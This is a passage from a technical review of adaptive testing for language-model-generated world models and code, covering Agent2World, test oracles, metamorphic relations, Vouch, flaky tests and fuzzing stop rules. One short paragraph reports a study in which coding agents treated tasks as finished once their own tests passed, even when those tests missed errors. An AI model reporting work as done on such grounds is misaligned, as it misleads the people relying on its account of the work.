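About one more game in 96 was winnable after testing. The agent playing the games may miss some winnable ones, as GPT-4 did in the original ByteSized32 study, but this result is still little evidence that testing made more games winnable.

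### First drafts and final versions

Hu and colleagues also compared the version from the first round with the final one. Both had the benefit of the researcher's report, so this comes closer to isolating the effect of testing and repair:

| Benchmark | Final version better | Final version worse |
|---|---|---|
| Planning domains (by mean F1) | 14% | 7% |
| Simulators (by return) | 68.8% | 0% |
| Text games (by the average of all measures) | 93% | 0% |

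The later rounds clearly helped with simulators and games, although some of the improvement might have come simply from having more attempts. Most planning domains scored the same before and after those rounds. This may be because a PDDL domain can't run by itself, so a tester first needs a problem file and a program that can apply the actions.

The errors that Hu and colleagues counted in the planning domains were all ones that a parser or validator can find, such as undeclared constants and mismatched brackets. The count therefore doesn't show whether the testers removed errors like the missing effect in fault B or the missing precondition in fault C.

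### Removing one agent at a time

To find out what each agent contributed, Hu and colleagues removed one at a time and ran the system on the simulators again.

| Version | Discrete accuracy | Discrete return | Continuous accuracy | Continuous return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.358 | 0.305 |
| No simulation tester | 0.892 | 0.572 | 0.329 | 0.158 |
| No unit tester | 0.617 | 0.386 | 0.303 | 0.170 |
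| No researcher | 0.879 | 0.441 | 0.340 | 0.220 |

Removing the simulation tester lowered accuracy in discrete environments by only 0.025 but lowered return by 0.26. This suggests that playing the program exposed errors that matter to a planner but hardly affect accuracy averaged over single steps. Removing the unit tester had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 0.30 and return by 0.45.

The researcher does no testing, but removing it also lowered return by 0.39. Many of these environments are public and have online documentation, so the researcher could look up their rules. Hu and colleagues blocked websites that held the benchmarks or their source code, and found that the pages the researcher retrieved shared no run of ten tokens with the reference programs, which makes copied code unlikely. A company's private system would have no such documentation for the researcher to find.

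Hu and colleagues also gave GIF-MCTS the same researcher. Its return in discrete environments rose from 0.684 to 0.796, which closed three quarters of the gap to Agent2World and left a difference of 0.04. In continuous environments its return fell from 0.181 to 0.150, about half of Agent2World's 0.305. This is the closest comparison between fixed recordings and adaptive tests, but the two systems also search for better programs in different ways, so the differences in return may not be due to the tests.

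The agents' contributions can't be added up, because the three drops in discrete return come to 1.10, more than the full system's return of 0.833. Without its unit tester, Agent2World had a lower return than a single attempt by the same language model (0.386 compared with 0.453). Perhaps the simulation tester's advice is harmful when nothing else checks the repairs, or perhaps the results vary a lot from run to run. Hu and colleagues give one average for each version, with no margin of error. They also didn't try removing both testers or replacing them with a fixed test suite.

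### Errors in each round

Hu and colleagues examined the simulators by hand after each round. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers out of 18 environments:

| Type of error | First draft | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | GIF-MCTS, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or type of inputs (signature) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Values in the wrong format | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
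| Wrong next state or reward (dynamics) | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Different results from identical runs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setup doesn't match the description | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Broken invariant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

In the first round, input and format errors fell by six while dynamics errors rose by six, probably because the first kind had hidden the second. If a program crashes whenever it receives an action, nobody can check whether it calculates the next state correctly. Some repairs may also have introduced new errors. Either way, stopping after one round would have left programs that ran more often but were still wrong.

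Agent2World finished with fewer errors than GIF-MCTS, but each had two dynamics errors, so the counts don't show an advantage on the errors that adaptive testing is meant to catch.

These counts must also leave out many errors, because the final programs for continuous environments had an average accuracy of 0.36, which is too low for nearly all of them to be right.

A program that Hu and colleagues present as a success shows what errors can remain after testing. It simulates Ant, a four-legged robot that should learn to walk forward. The program calculates how each joint moves, but the legs never affect the speed of the body, which drifts and slows down. Since the program also penalizes effort, a planner using it would do best to keep the legs still. The program starts, returns values in the right format and gives repeatable results, so it could pass every kind of test in the unit tester's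 instructions. A more useful test would push with the legs and check whether the robot's speed changes.

### Tokens and time

The table gives the average tokens that each system read and wrote per world model, again with GPT-4.1 mini.

| Benchmark | Earlier system | Agent2World | Share used by the two testers | Time, earlier system | Time, Agent2World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning domains | 11,700 | 44,600 | 36% | 65 seconds | 63 seconds |
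| Simulators | 35,500 | 97,200 | 49% | 259 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Text games | 52,000 | 106,200 | 52% | 291 seconds | 260 seconds |

Agent2World used two to four times as many tokens as the earlier systems but took about as long. One reason is that it ran three rounds on each simulator, compared with ten for GIF-MCTS.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain Agent2World's better results. Hu and colleagues also had the model write several simulators and choose the best, which used about 85,000 tokens. This method averaged a return of 0.332 over all 18 environments, compared with 0.481 for Agent2World. Testing also requires computation only once, because a planner can use the finished program repeatedly without calling a language model.

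### Training on programs the testers accepted

The testers can also help select training data. Hu and colleagues ran Agent2World on 2,400 new tasks and kept 1,526 records of the developer's work, including the failed drafts and repairs. Each record had to end with a program that ran and satisfied the testers. They used these records to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

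When Agent2World used the trained model, its return in discrete environments rose from 0.300 to 0.533, and the share of winnable games rose from 6.5% to 10.4%. The average relative improvement was 31%. Before training, Agent2World did worse than GIF-MCTS with the same model in discrete environments (0.300 compared with 0.336), so a testing team may need a reasonably capable language model to be useful.

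On planning domains, the model learned to write many more files that parse, raising executability from 27.7% to 44.6%. But it improved little at stating when an action is possible, and its score for preconditions rose only from 16.4 to 17.4.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the testers. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4.1 mini produced the training records, but according to an appendix, Llama itself did. If it was GPT-4.1 mini, Llama may have improved largely by imitating a stronger model. Comparing the trained model with a version trained on unfiltered records would help settle this, but Hu and colleagues compare it only with the original.

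Testers' mistakes could also carry over into training, because every false pass becomes a wrong example. Schwoebel and colleagues trained a language model on trajectories from simulators they had verified, which improved its performance on simulators it had never seen. When they corrupted the answers in the training data, they found that the gains depended more on exact answers than on task variety. Their model wasn't learning to write simulators, so the effect on Agent2World's developer could be smaller.

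### Newer systems and models

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B are far behind the leading models of late 2026, which would probably make few of the input and format errors that were common in Agent2World's first drafts. I found no published rerun of Agent2World with a current model, but several 2026 studies offer evidence on whether the remaining errors are still a problem.

The closest successor for planning domains is *PDDLCoder*, from August 2026. It gives one agent tools for editing PDDL, checking syntax, running a planner and asking a second agent to criticise the plan. The first agent chooses its next tool based on what has gone wrong. The critic sees the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL, so it can't simply accept the assumptions in the PDDL. In a domain where a robot sorts rings onto pegs, the critic could point out that a plan moved a ring from underneath another.

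The researchers ran five versions on 106 problems with DeepSeek v4 Flash, then tried each plan in a separate simulated environment. In one version, the critic read the planner's raw output instead of a plan rewritten in the environment's actions.

| Version | Files with syntax errors | No plan found | Plan failed in the environment | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses its tools | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
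| Same tools in a fixed order | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 |
| Critic reads raw plans | 7 | 1 | 11 | 87 |
| No plan critic | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Editing tools only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |

Adding the syntax checks and the planner to the editing tools raised the number of solved problems only from 68 to 73. Fewer files had no plan, but more of the plans failed in the environment. Adding the critic then cut those failures from 28 to 9. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 that wrong models can pass a check by a planner alone and that examining their behaviour can catch many of them.

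Adaptive tool choice also did much better than the fixed order, but it used more than four times as many input tokens, although fewer output tokens. The researchers ran each version once, on only four domains. In one of those, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, removing the critic raised the success rate from 75% to 85%. The choice of language model mattered even more than the tools. The same system solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout.

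More feedback doesn't always improve a generated world model. In Oswald and colleagues' study of plan and landmark feedback, GPT-5 mini's version of a hiking domain scored 90% on average with plan feedback alone and 77% with both kinds.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) compares feedback with independent restarts for language models that write lists of rules, with the same limit on attempts. On random grids, the share of cases that the rules covered rose about 14 percentage points more with feedback from a verifier than with restarts. On another group of tasks, restarts achieved most of the gain that feedback did. The paper also cites earlier work on deterministic tasks in which trying again was as effective as feedback.

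Other recent systems combine several kinds of check. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that runs a plan through a PDDL validator, then tries it in a simulator, and uses both results to revise the plan and the planning model. The survey *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) groups Agent2World with newer systems that build simulators, including one that reviews a simulation's images and physics before repairing its code.

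Current models also write programs that run but don't model the world correctly. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs for Blender, a 3D graphics tool, to create a scene and make it behave as described. On most tasks, programs written by models working as coding agents ran nearly every time. For models that wrote code without an agent's tools, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra fix any technical errors that stopped the programs from running, without changing the intended scene or behaviour. Many more of the programs then ran, but their scores for modelling the world improved only modestly.

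## How can a test tell a right answer from a wrong one?

A computer can generate thousands of test inputs in seconds, but deciding whether each result is right is often much harder. This difficulty is called the test oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. To judge whether "no" is the right answer for 1900, someone needs to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

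Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write test oracles or act as oracles themselves. They argue that how much to trust a verdict depends on where the expected answer came from. A leap-year test that expects "no" for 1900 could take that answer from written requirements or from whatever the program currently returns, and the test would look the same either way. In just over half of the studies, the oracle used no written specification.

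### Sources of the right answer

| Source | How it works | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | Run both programs on the same input and compare the results | The reference is right | Both programs have the same error, or both results are acceptable |
| Specification | Work out the result from written requirements | The requirements are complete and correct | They leave out a case, or the tester misreads them |
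| Invariant | Check a condition that must always hold | Every correct program meets the condition | A wrong program meets it too |
| Metamorphic relation | Compare the results of two related runs | Every correct program follows the relation | Both results are wrong but still fit the relation |
| Majority of candidates | Run several programs and take the most common result | Most are right, or the wrong ones disagree with each other | Programs with the same mistake outvote the right ones |
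| Language-model judge | Ask a model whether the result is right | The model can work out the answer | It makes the programmer's mistake, or accepts a plausible result |

A reference program is very useful when one exists. In their survey of generated unit tests, Chu and colleagues describe a system that ran tests on two versions of fastjson, a Java library for reading and writing data, and reported 59 bugs in the newer version. Developers confirmed 47 of them. But a new program often has no reference program to compare it with.

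A language-model judge might compare a result with one of the other sources, such as a specification or a person's criteria, or it might rely only on what it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal therefore treat "language model as judge" as a way of reaching a verdict, which doesn't by itself give a reason to trust that verdict.

### Comparing two related runs

A metamorphic relation lets a test check a program without knowing the right output, by comparing the outputs of two runs. For example, adding 400 to a year does not change whether it is a leap year, so a test can compare the results for 1900 and 2300. This would catch a function that gives different answers for the two years, but it would miss one that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4, because that function wrongly returns "yes" for both.

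The choice of relation matters in the robot domain too. Renaming the boxes shouldn't change the length of the shortest plan, but both faulty domains pass this test. A more useful relation is that each extra box adds four actions, because the robot has to go back, pick up the box, return and drop it. In the correct domain, the shortest plan grows from three actions with one box to seven with two. With fault C, which lets the robot pick up a box when its hand is full, it grows only to five. With fault B, where dropping a box doesn't free the hand, no plan exists for two boxes. The relation catches both faults, but it would also wrongly reject a correct domain in which the robot has a basket.

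### Taking a majority vote

*Semantic Voting* (2026) selects a program by vote. It runs every candidate on the same inputs, groups the programs whose results match, and usually chooses the shortest program from the largest group.

Suppose each of five programs has a 70% chance of being right on some input. If their mistakes are independent, at least three are right 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, voting is right 70% of the time, no better than using one program. Voting can even lower accuracy on hard problems. If each program has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong ones agree, the right answer wins only 32% of the time.

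Programs written by different models do share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had 23 models write programs in three programming languages from one specification for missile-defence software. The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of bug that recurred in programs that looked different. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which voting did up to 32.3 percentage points worse than always choosing a correct answer when the candidates included one.

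### Wrong expected values

A language model that writes a test usually has to state the expected result, which it can get wrong. In one study that Chu and colleagues cite, wrong or failed assertions accounted for 85.5% of the failures when the generated tests ran.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, studied how much a written specification helps. Two Claude models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some unusual cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests under several conditions. On eight tasks, 30 of the 48 functions were wrong, and the tests caught these numbers of them:

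| What the tester received | Wrong functions caught |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 0 of 30 |
| The request, with an instruction to plan the tests | 2 of 30 |
| The request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The request and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The request and the rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

The rules also reduced false alarms. On three other tasks, the tester that had only the request and the instruction about edge cases rejected correct code in 33% of its checks, while the tester with the list of rules never did. For a function that turned a positive number into a spreadsheet column name, the tester without the rules treated an error as the correct result for column 0 in all three attempts, but the reference program returned empty text.

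Property-based tests can also fail a correct function. They caught 28 of the 30 wrong functions, but two of the 15 sets of tests required the function to reject "IIII" as a Roman numeral, even though the specification allowed it.

A wrong expected value can also lead to a bad repair. One function had to leave out units that were zero when writing a duration, so one hour should be "1h". The tester without the rules expected "1h 0m 0s", and none of the functions repaired with its tests was correct.

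This experiment is probably better evidence about the value of written requirements than about how well models write tests. The requests left out rules that the final check enforced, so a tester without those rules sometimes had to guess. The advantage also depends on the rules being complete. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the number of wrong functions caught fell from 30 to 6. On another eight tasks, where the algorithm was the hard part, none of the 45 valid programs was wrong, so there were no errors for the tests to catch.

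### Tests that protect a bug

A tester that reads a faulty program may assume it does what its author intended. The resulting test passes on the faulty program and fails once someone fixes it.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They put small faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. It could revise each test up to six times to make it pass and run the changed lines.

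Of the 16,416 resulting tests, about 15% passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, while only 4% failed on the faulty version and passed on the correct one. Another 52% passed on both versions, and 29% failed on both. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser (a component that searches for the best settings), so an ordinary call to the function caused an error, and the generated test passed only if that error occurred.

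Charoosaei and colleagues found that 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault, depending on the project, still did so at the end of the history they studied.

The faults were artificial, and asking for tests that pass made this outcome more likely. But many test generators also require passing tests, because they are designed to catch later changes in behaviour. They discard any test that keeps failing, which here would have removed every test that revealed a fault.

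### Hiding the program from the tester

One possible remedy is to have the tester work from the task description alone. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis tried this with five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They collected wrong programs the models had written for three sets of programming problems. For each problem, they kept the program that failed the fewest existing tests, so most of the faults were hard to find.

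The same model then wrote tests, either in the conversation where it had written the program or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. The tests from new conversations detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests from the original conversations. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

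Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests based on the description alone often triggered fewer faults but detected more of them. Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the difference, which probably came from better expected results. This suggests that a tester could read the code to choose inputs but work out the expected results from the description.

Hiding the code from the tester doesn't help if the tester misreads the description the same way the programmer did. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which a model wrote a program and, separately, a postcondition to check the program's results. Both contained the same flawed calculation, so the postcondition accepted the wrong program.

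Using a different model as the tester might help, because language models can recognise and favour their own work, according to *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026). However, the paper also cites evidence that different models increasingly make the same errors. The shared bugs in the missile-defence programs also suggest that a different model might miss some of these errors.

### Turning tests into runtime checkers

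Tests people have already written are another source of right answers, but each covers only one situation. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such tests into runtime checkers, which look for errors while a program is in use.

Their example comes from ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers and stores information in a tree. An existing test adds a child to part of the tree, removes it and checks that the list of children is empty. If a bug made the program always return an empty list, this test would still pass.

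To make a checker from the test, FlyCatcher follows these steps:

1. A language model identifies the operations that change the relevant information, here adding and removing children.
2. The model writes a checker that keeps its own record of the children, called a shadow state, and updates it after each of these operations.
3. FlyCatcher runs the checker alongside other tests and returns any errors to the model for correction.

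The finished checker compares its record with the program's list. After the program adds a child, the record contains one child but the faulty program's list is empty, so the checker reports an error.

FlyCatcher produced 334 checkers from 400 tests of four large Java systems. Souza and colleagues judged 300 of them correct after running them with tests that FlyCatcher hadn't used. Its checkers detected 5.2 times as many deliberately added faults as an earlier tool's checkers did. Running the checkers with passing tests can reveal false alarms, but it can't show that a checker checks everything it should. If the original test requires the wrong behaviour, the checker may require it too.

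### A simulator that reproduced history but ignored a change

Metamorphic relations can also help decide whether to trust a single answer. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) studied generated simulators of processes such as handling loan applications. People use these simulators to explore what would happen if something changed.

In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form. One generated simulator read each applicant's time from the records but ignored it and used one day for everyone. It reproduced every recorded outcome in all four runs, and the system that generated it gave it a perfect score. But when it was tested on an applicant who finished the form in one second, its answer was a day late.

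Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built Vouch to catch such errors. For each question, it does the following:

1. A language model turns the question into a precise change, such as "one technician is unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00". Ordinary code checks that the change makes sense for this process.
2. Vouch runs the simulator on the original records and requires it to reproduce the recorded outcomes exactly.
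3. It runs tests aimed at the requested kind of change.
4. It saves any failure, so that it can decline later questions that depend on the same kind of change to the same part of the process.

Vouch accepts an answer without examining it, and only if the simulator has failed none of these checks and has passed at least one test that uses the changed input.

To test the loan simulator, Vouch can add an hour to the time another applicant spends on the form. That applicant's results should change, but nothing before the form should. The faulty simulator's results stay the same, so Vouch does not accept its answer. Other changes need different relations. If a worker is made unavailable for some hours, that worker must not start a task during them. If an application is removed, nothing that happened before it arrived should change.

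### What Vouch caught

The main results cover 62 programs built by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations. Matching these programs with questions about possible changes gave 7,056 pairs. Separate, independently checked simulators provided the right answers.

| Check | Share of pairs with a trusted answer | Wrong answers trusted |
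|---|---|---|
| The generating system's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| Replaying recorded history | 85.1% | 207 |
| Replaying history and running generic input tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Agreement with an answer Claude Haiku worked out from the rules and records | 66.7% | 33 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Without further checks, 4.4% of the programs' answers were wrong. The generic tests changed randomly chosen kinds of input and checked whether the results changed. They caught almost none of the errors that replaying history had missed, so the improvement came from testing the requested change.

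Most of the wrong answers (195 of 277) came from questions about the probability that a case would take one route rather than another. In one question, a loan application should have finished after about 57.5 hours under the new probabilities, but six programs still gave the recorded answer of about 13 hours. Vouch found another application that should also have changed route, but its results stayed the same, so Vouch declined the answer.

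The benefit of Vouch depended heavily on how the programs were built. All 202 wrong answers that the history check missed and Vouch caught came from programs built by one system, OTF-Tools. For programs from another system, DEVS-Gen, the history check and Vouch each let five wrong answers through. The 16 programs written by a coding agent gave no wrong answers, so any answer Vouch rejected from them would have been correct.

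### Correct answers that Vouch declined

Vouch declined 430 of the programs' 6,075 correct answers, or 7.1%. Replaying history alone would have declined almost two thirds of those 430. Vouch declined 202 more wrong answers than that check would have, and 153 more correct ones.

Some of these losses occurred because Vouch reused old test failures. If a program failed a test for removing a particular machine, Vouch declined every later question about that machine, even when the program's answer was right. Retesting for each question would have kept 71 more correct answers and caught the same wrong ones, but it would have raised the average number of extra program runs per question from 1.54 to 1.92.

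Vouch was no use after a real change in policy. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added one worker to a team and asked questions under the new rules. Every program failed the history check, so Vouch rejected all their answers. That kept out the wrong answers, which were nearly half of the total, but also all the correct ones. Accepting answers that matched Claude Haiku's own reading worked better here. It gave answers to 47.4% of the questions, and none were wrong.

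The results may not carry over fully to real businesses. The loan and pharmacy records were simulated and listed every random value, which a real company wouldn't know in advance. The researchers also wrote the relations by hand for each kind of change, so Vouch could miss faults they didn't anticipate. Claude models helped write both the reference simulators and the programs under test. If a simulator and a program contain the same mistake about the rules, the study would count wrong answers as correct, though separate checks of the reference answers make this less likely.

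### Language-model judges compared with tests

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also compared Vouch with judges that used Claude Haiku 5.5. To make the comparison fair, they had each judge trust about as many answers as Vouch did on the same sample.

| What the judge could do | Wrong answers among those the judge trusted | Wrong answers among those Vouch trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Read the program, the question and the answer | 1.1% | 0.2% |
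| Read the program and give one verdict for all questions about a run | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Read everything and run the program | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The judge that could run the program did so in only 41.8% of cases and decided the rest by reading. It had no instructions on how to test, so better instructions might have helped.

Stronger judges did better. On 101 answers, a judge using Claude Sonnet 5.5 trusted 94.1% and Vouch trusted 84.2%, and neither trusted a wrong answer. When the judge had to trust the same number of answers as Vouch, the two tied. These small samples contained at most four wrong answers, too few to tell whether a strong judge would be as reliable as Vouch on a larger set.

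Judging results can be harder for a model than writing tests. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) found that four older models were better at writing assertions for Java programs than at deciding whether existing assertions were right.

Newer models also have trouble judging finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models to review code from projects of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. The models were right only 53% of the time. Ten coding agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed an average of 51% of the projects. They usually treated a request as finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake.

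In another trial, the agents were told when their code failed hidden tests, but not what was wrong, and had one chance to repair it. This raised the completion rate to 59%. The hidden tests came from the projects' own developers, so they didn't depend on the agents' understanding of the request.

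## What does adaptive testing cost, and when are fixed tests better?

Rerunning a fixed test suite takes little time or money. An adaptive tester has to choose a new input after each result, and if the tester is a language model, every choice takes time and money. Someone also has to check its reports, and adaptive testing has no set end point.

### Computation and people's time

Maaz and colleagues ran an agent on 933 Python modules at a total cost of $5,474. On average, each module took 8.8 minutes and 2.4 million tokens and cost $5.87. Agent2World used two to four times as many tokens as earlier systems.

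Paying people to review bug reports can easily cost more than the computation. The agent wrote 984 reports. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take a person 164 hours, longer than the 137 hours the agent ran. If the researchers' sample was typical, over 40% of that time would go on false alarms. The reports are also hard to judge. When two researchers separately scored the same 50 reports, they agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.31.

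Ranking the reports helps identify real bugs. A language model gave full marks to 21 reports under a revised scoring guide, and 18 of them described real bugs. But someone who read only those 21 reports would miss hundreds of other real bugs.

Fixing real bugs also takes time. When the study came out, maintainers had confirmed 65 of the new bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported but had fixed only 23.

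Some researchers try to predict where testing will be useful. *RM -RF* describes a model that predicts, without running a test, whether the test will work, reach new code and catch more faults. *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses risk estimates to choose which days' code changes should get extra fuzzing. In simulations based on 15 C and C++ projects, its most efficient strategy still needed about 92 fuzzing sessions for each vulnerability it found.

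### Flaky tests and sandboxes

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Flaky tests cause problems in any suite, but they can do more harm in an adaptive loop. One chance failure can send the tester looking for an error that doesn't exist, or lead a language model to try to fix code that was already correct.

Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, had GPT-4o and a Mistral model extend the test suites of four database systems. They ran each new test 30 times and found 115 flaky ones. Less than 1% of the passing tests for each system were flaky, but two of the systems had no flaky tests before. Of the flaky tests, 72 expected rows in an order that the database doesn't guarantee.

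The models also copied flakiness from existing tests. When the researchers added a check that randomly failed half the time, the models copied it into two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA, a commercial database, and half of those for MySQL.

Repeating a test can reveal that it is flaky, but rare failures are easy to miss. If a test fails by chance with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one failure in k runs is

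1 − (1 − q)^k.

Running a test 30 times has a 99% chance of producing at least one failure if the test fails 15% of the time, but only a 26% chance if it fails 1% of the time. Thirty runs also use 30 times as much compute as one.

Generated tests can damage the machine they run on, so testers usually run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited resources. One generated test for SAP HANA tried to reserve a huge amount of memory, leaving too little for other work on the server. Berndt and colleagues gave each sandbox a fixed share of the machine and stopped any test that ran for more than five minutes. But a sandbox can also cause false alarms. Eight of SQLite's existing tests failed because each had to run ten tasks at once, which the researchers' setup didn't allow.

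### When to stop

Unlike a fixed suite, a fuzzer can run forever, so it needs a stopping rule. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping when the fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new branches of the code in 15 minutes. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't estimate how likely the next test is to reveal a bug.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapted a method from ecology to estimate this. If an ecologist catches 1,000 insects and many species appear only once, there are probably more species to find. If every species has appeared many times, there are probably few left. In testing, a "species" is a kind of behaviour, such as a particular path through the code. If f₁ behaviours have each appeared in exactly one of n tests, then

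chance that the next test shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

Suppose a tester plays a generated game 200 times and records how each session ends. There are 150 wins, 38 losses, 8 draws and four other endings that occur once each. The chance that the next session ends in a new way is about 4/200, or 2%, so the tester can expect a new ending about once every 50 sessions.

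This works because, if the 200 sessions are put in random order, the last one shows something new only if no other session ended the same way. Four sessions have such one-off endings, so the chance is 4/200. The next session should be about as likely to show something new.

If only two endings have appeared exactly once after 1,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session reaches a new ending falls to 0.2%. At 5 cents a session, the expected cost of finding another ending rises from $2.50 to $25, and the tester can decide whether to pay that.

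A new ending may not be a bug, so the chance of finding a new bug is usually lower than the estimate. But this holds only if a bug would show up as a new ending. If the game sometimes gives the wrong score for an ordinary win, counting endings would not reveal it.

Böhme tried the method on a fuzzer testing libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images:

| Time | Inputs run | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Inputs needed per new path |
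|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 0.0007% | 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.00008% | 1.3 million |

The fuzzer had not caused a crash after a week. A related formula uses the paths seen once or twice to estimate how many paths the fuzzer could ever reach. After 24 hours, the estimated total was about 5,200 paths, of which the fuzzer had found 98%. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, more than the estimated total, so such estimates are only a rough guide.

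The simple estimate can be much too high when one test reaches many new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which 1,021 pieces of code have each run in only one of 100 tests. The simple estimate is 1,021 divided by 100, or 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that reached at least one such piece. Three of the 100 tests did, so their estimate is 3%.

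This correction worked well on FreeType, a library that draws fonts. After 24 hours of fuzzing, the old method counted 425 pieces of code and the new one counted 59 tests. The fuzzer then ran the same number of inputs again, and 58 of them reached new code, close to the new method's count. Across eight programs, a tester who used the old estimate to decide when to stop would waste about seven times as much time as one who used the new one.

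Those results are for fuzzers that ignore what earlier inputs did. An adaptive fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given error as it learns which inputs reach new parts of the program, so the simple estimate of risk tends to be too low, as Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Someone who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The researchers developed other estimates that account for the fuzzer's learning.

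All these studies used fuzzers. The simple estimate could be even less reliable when the tester is a language model, which can change its whole approach from one test to the next. The estimates also describe only the inputs that the tester would produce. Like the bound ln(1/δ)/N for random games, they don't limit how often a planner or a user will run into an error.

### Comparing models fairly

Benchmarks usually use fixed tests because two models' scores are comparable only if both are given the same test. Suppose two models each write a game with five faults. In the first game, an adaptive tester notices an odd score, investigates and finds all five faults. In the second, it gets stuck on the opening screen and finds only one. The second model would score better even though both games have the same number of faults.

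Scores vary even on fixed tests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so an improvement of two or three points may be chance. Anthropic also found a gap of 6 points on one coding benchmark between the sandboxes with the most and the fewest resources, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). An adaptive tester would add another source of variation.

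One compromise is to search for good tests adaptively, then freeze them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote extra tests for code related to each fix, then made subtly wrong versions of the developers' patches and wrote more tests to reject any that still passed. Because the search targeted these altered patches, it didn't single out any one agent's mistakes.

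The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 wrong patches had passed because the original test used only a text password. The new test also used a numeric password, which those patches failed to convert to text.

The search cost $4.98 for each task where the new tests caught at least one wrong patch, compared with $80 for UTBoost, the earlier system that added tests to SWE-bench. But the researchers had to inspect all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 of them, they had to correct the new tests because they required details of the developers' own solution. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches would fall to 1,683, or about 15%.

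Another compromise is to give every program the same tester and the same budget. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, built PlaytestArena, which has 200 browser games for models to write. People wrote 1,548 criteria in advance, such as enemies moving towards the player. GPT-5.5 then plays each game for up to ten minutes and marks each criterion pass or fail. It agreed with people on 87.9% of criteria, while people agreed with each other on 91.4%.

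The researchers also had two other models judge the same games, which GPT-5.4 had written in three ways:

| Judge | Written in one attempt | Built and run repeatedly, but not played (OpenGame) | Played and revised (Play2Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.6% | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.9% | 54.2% | 70.8% |
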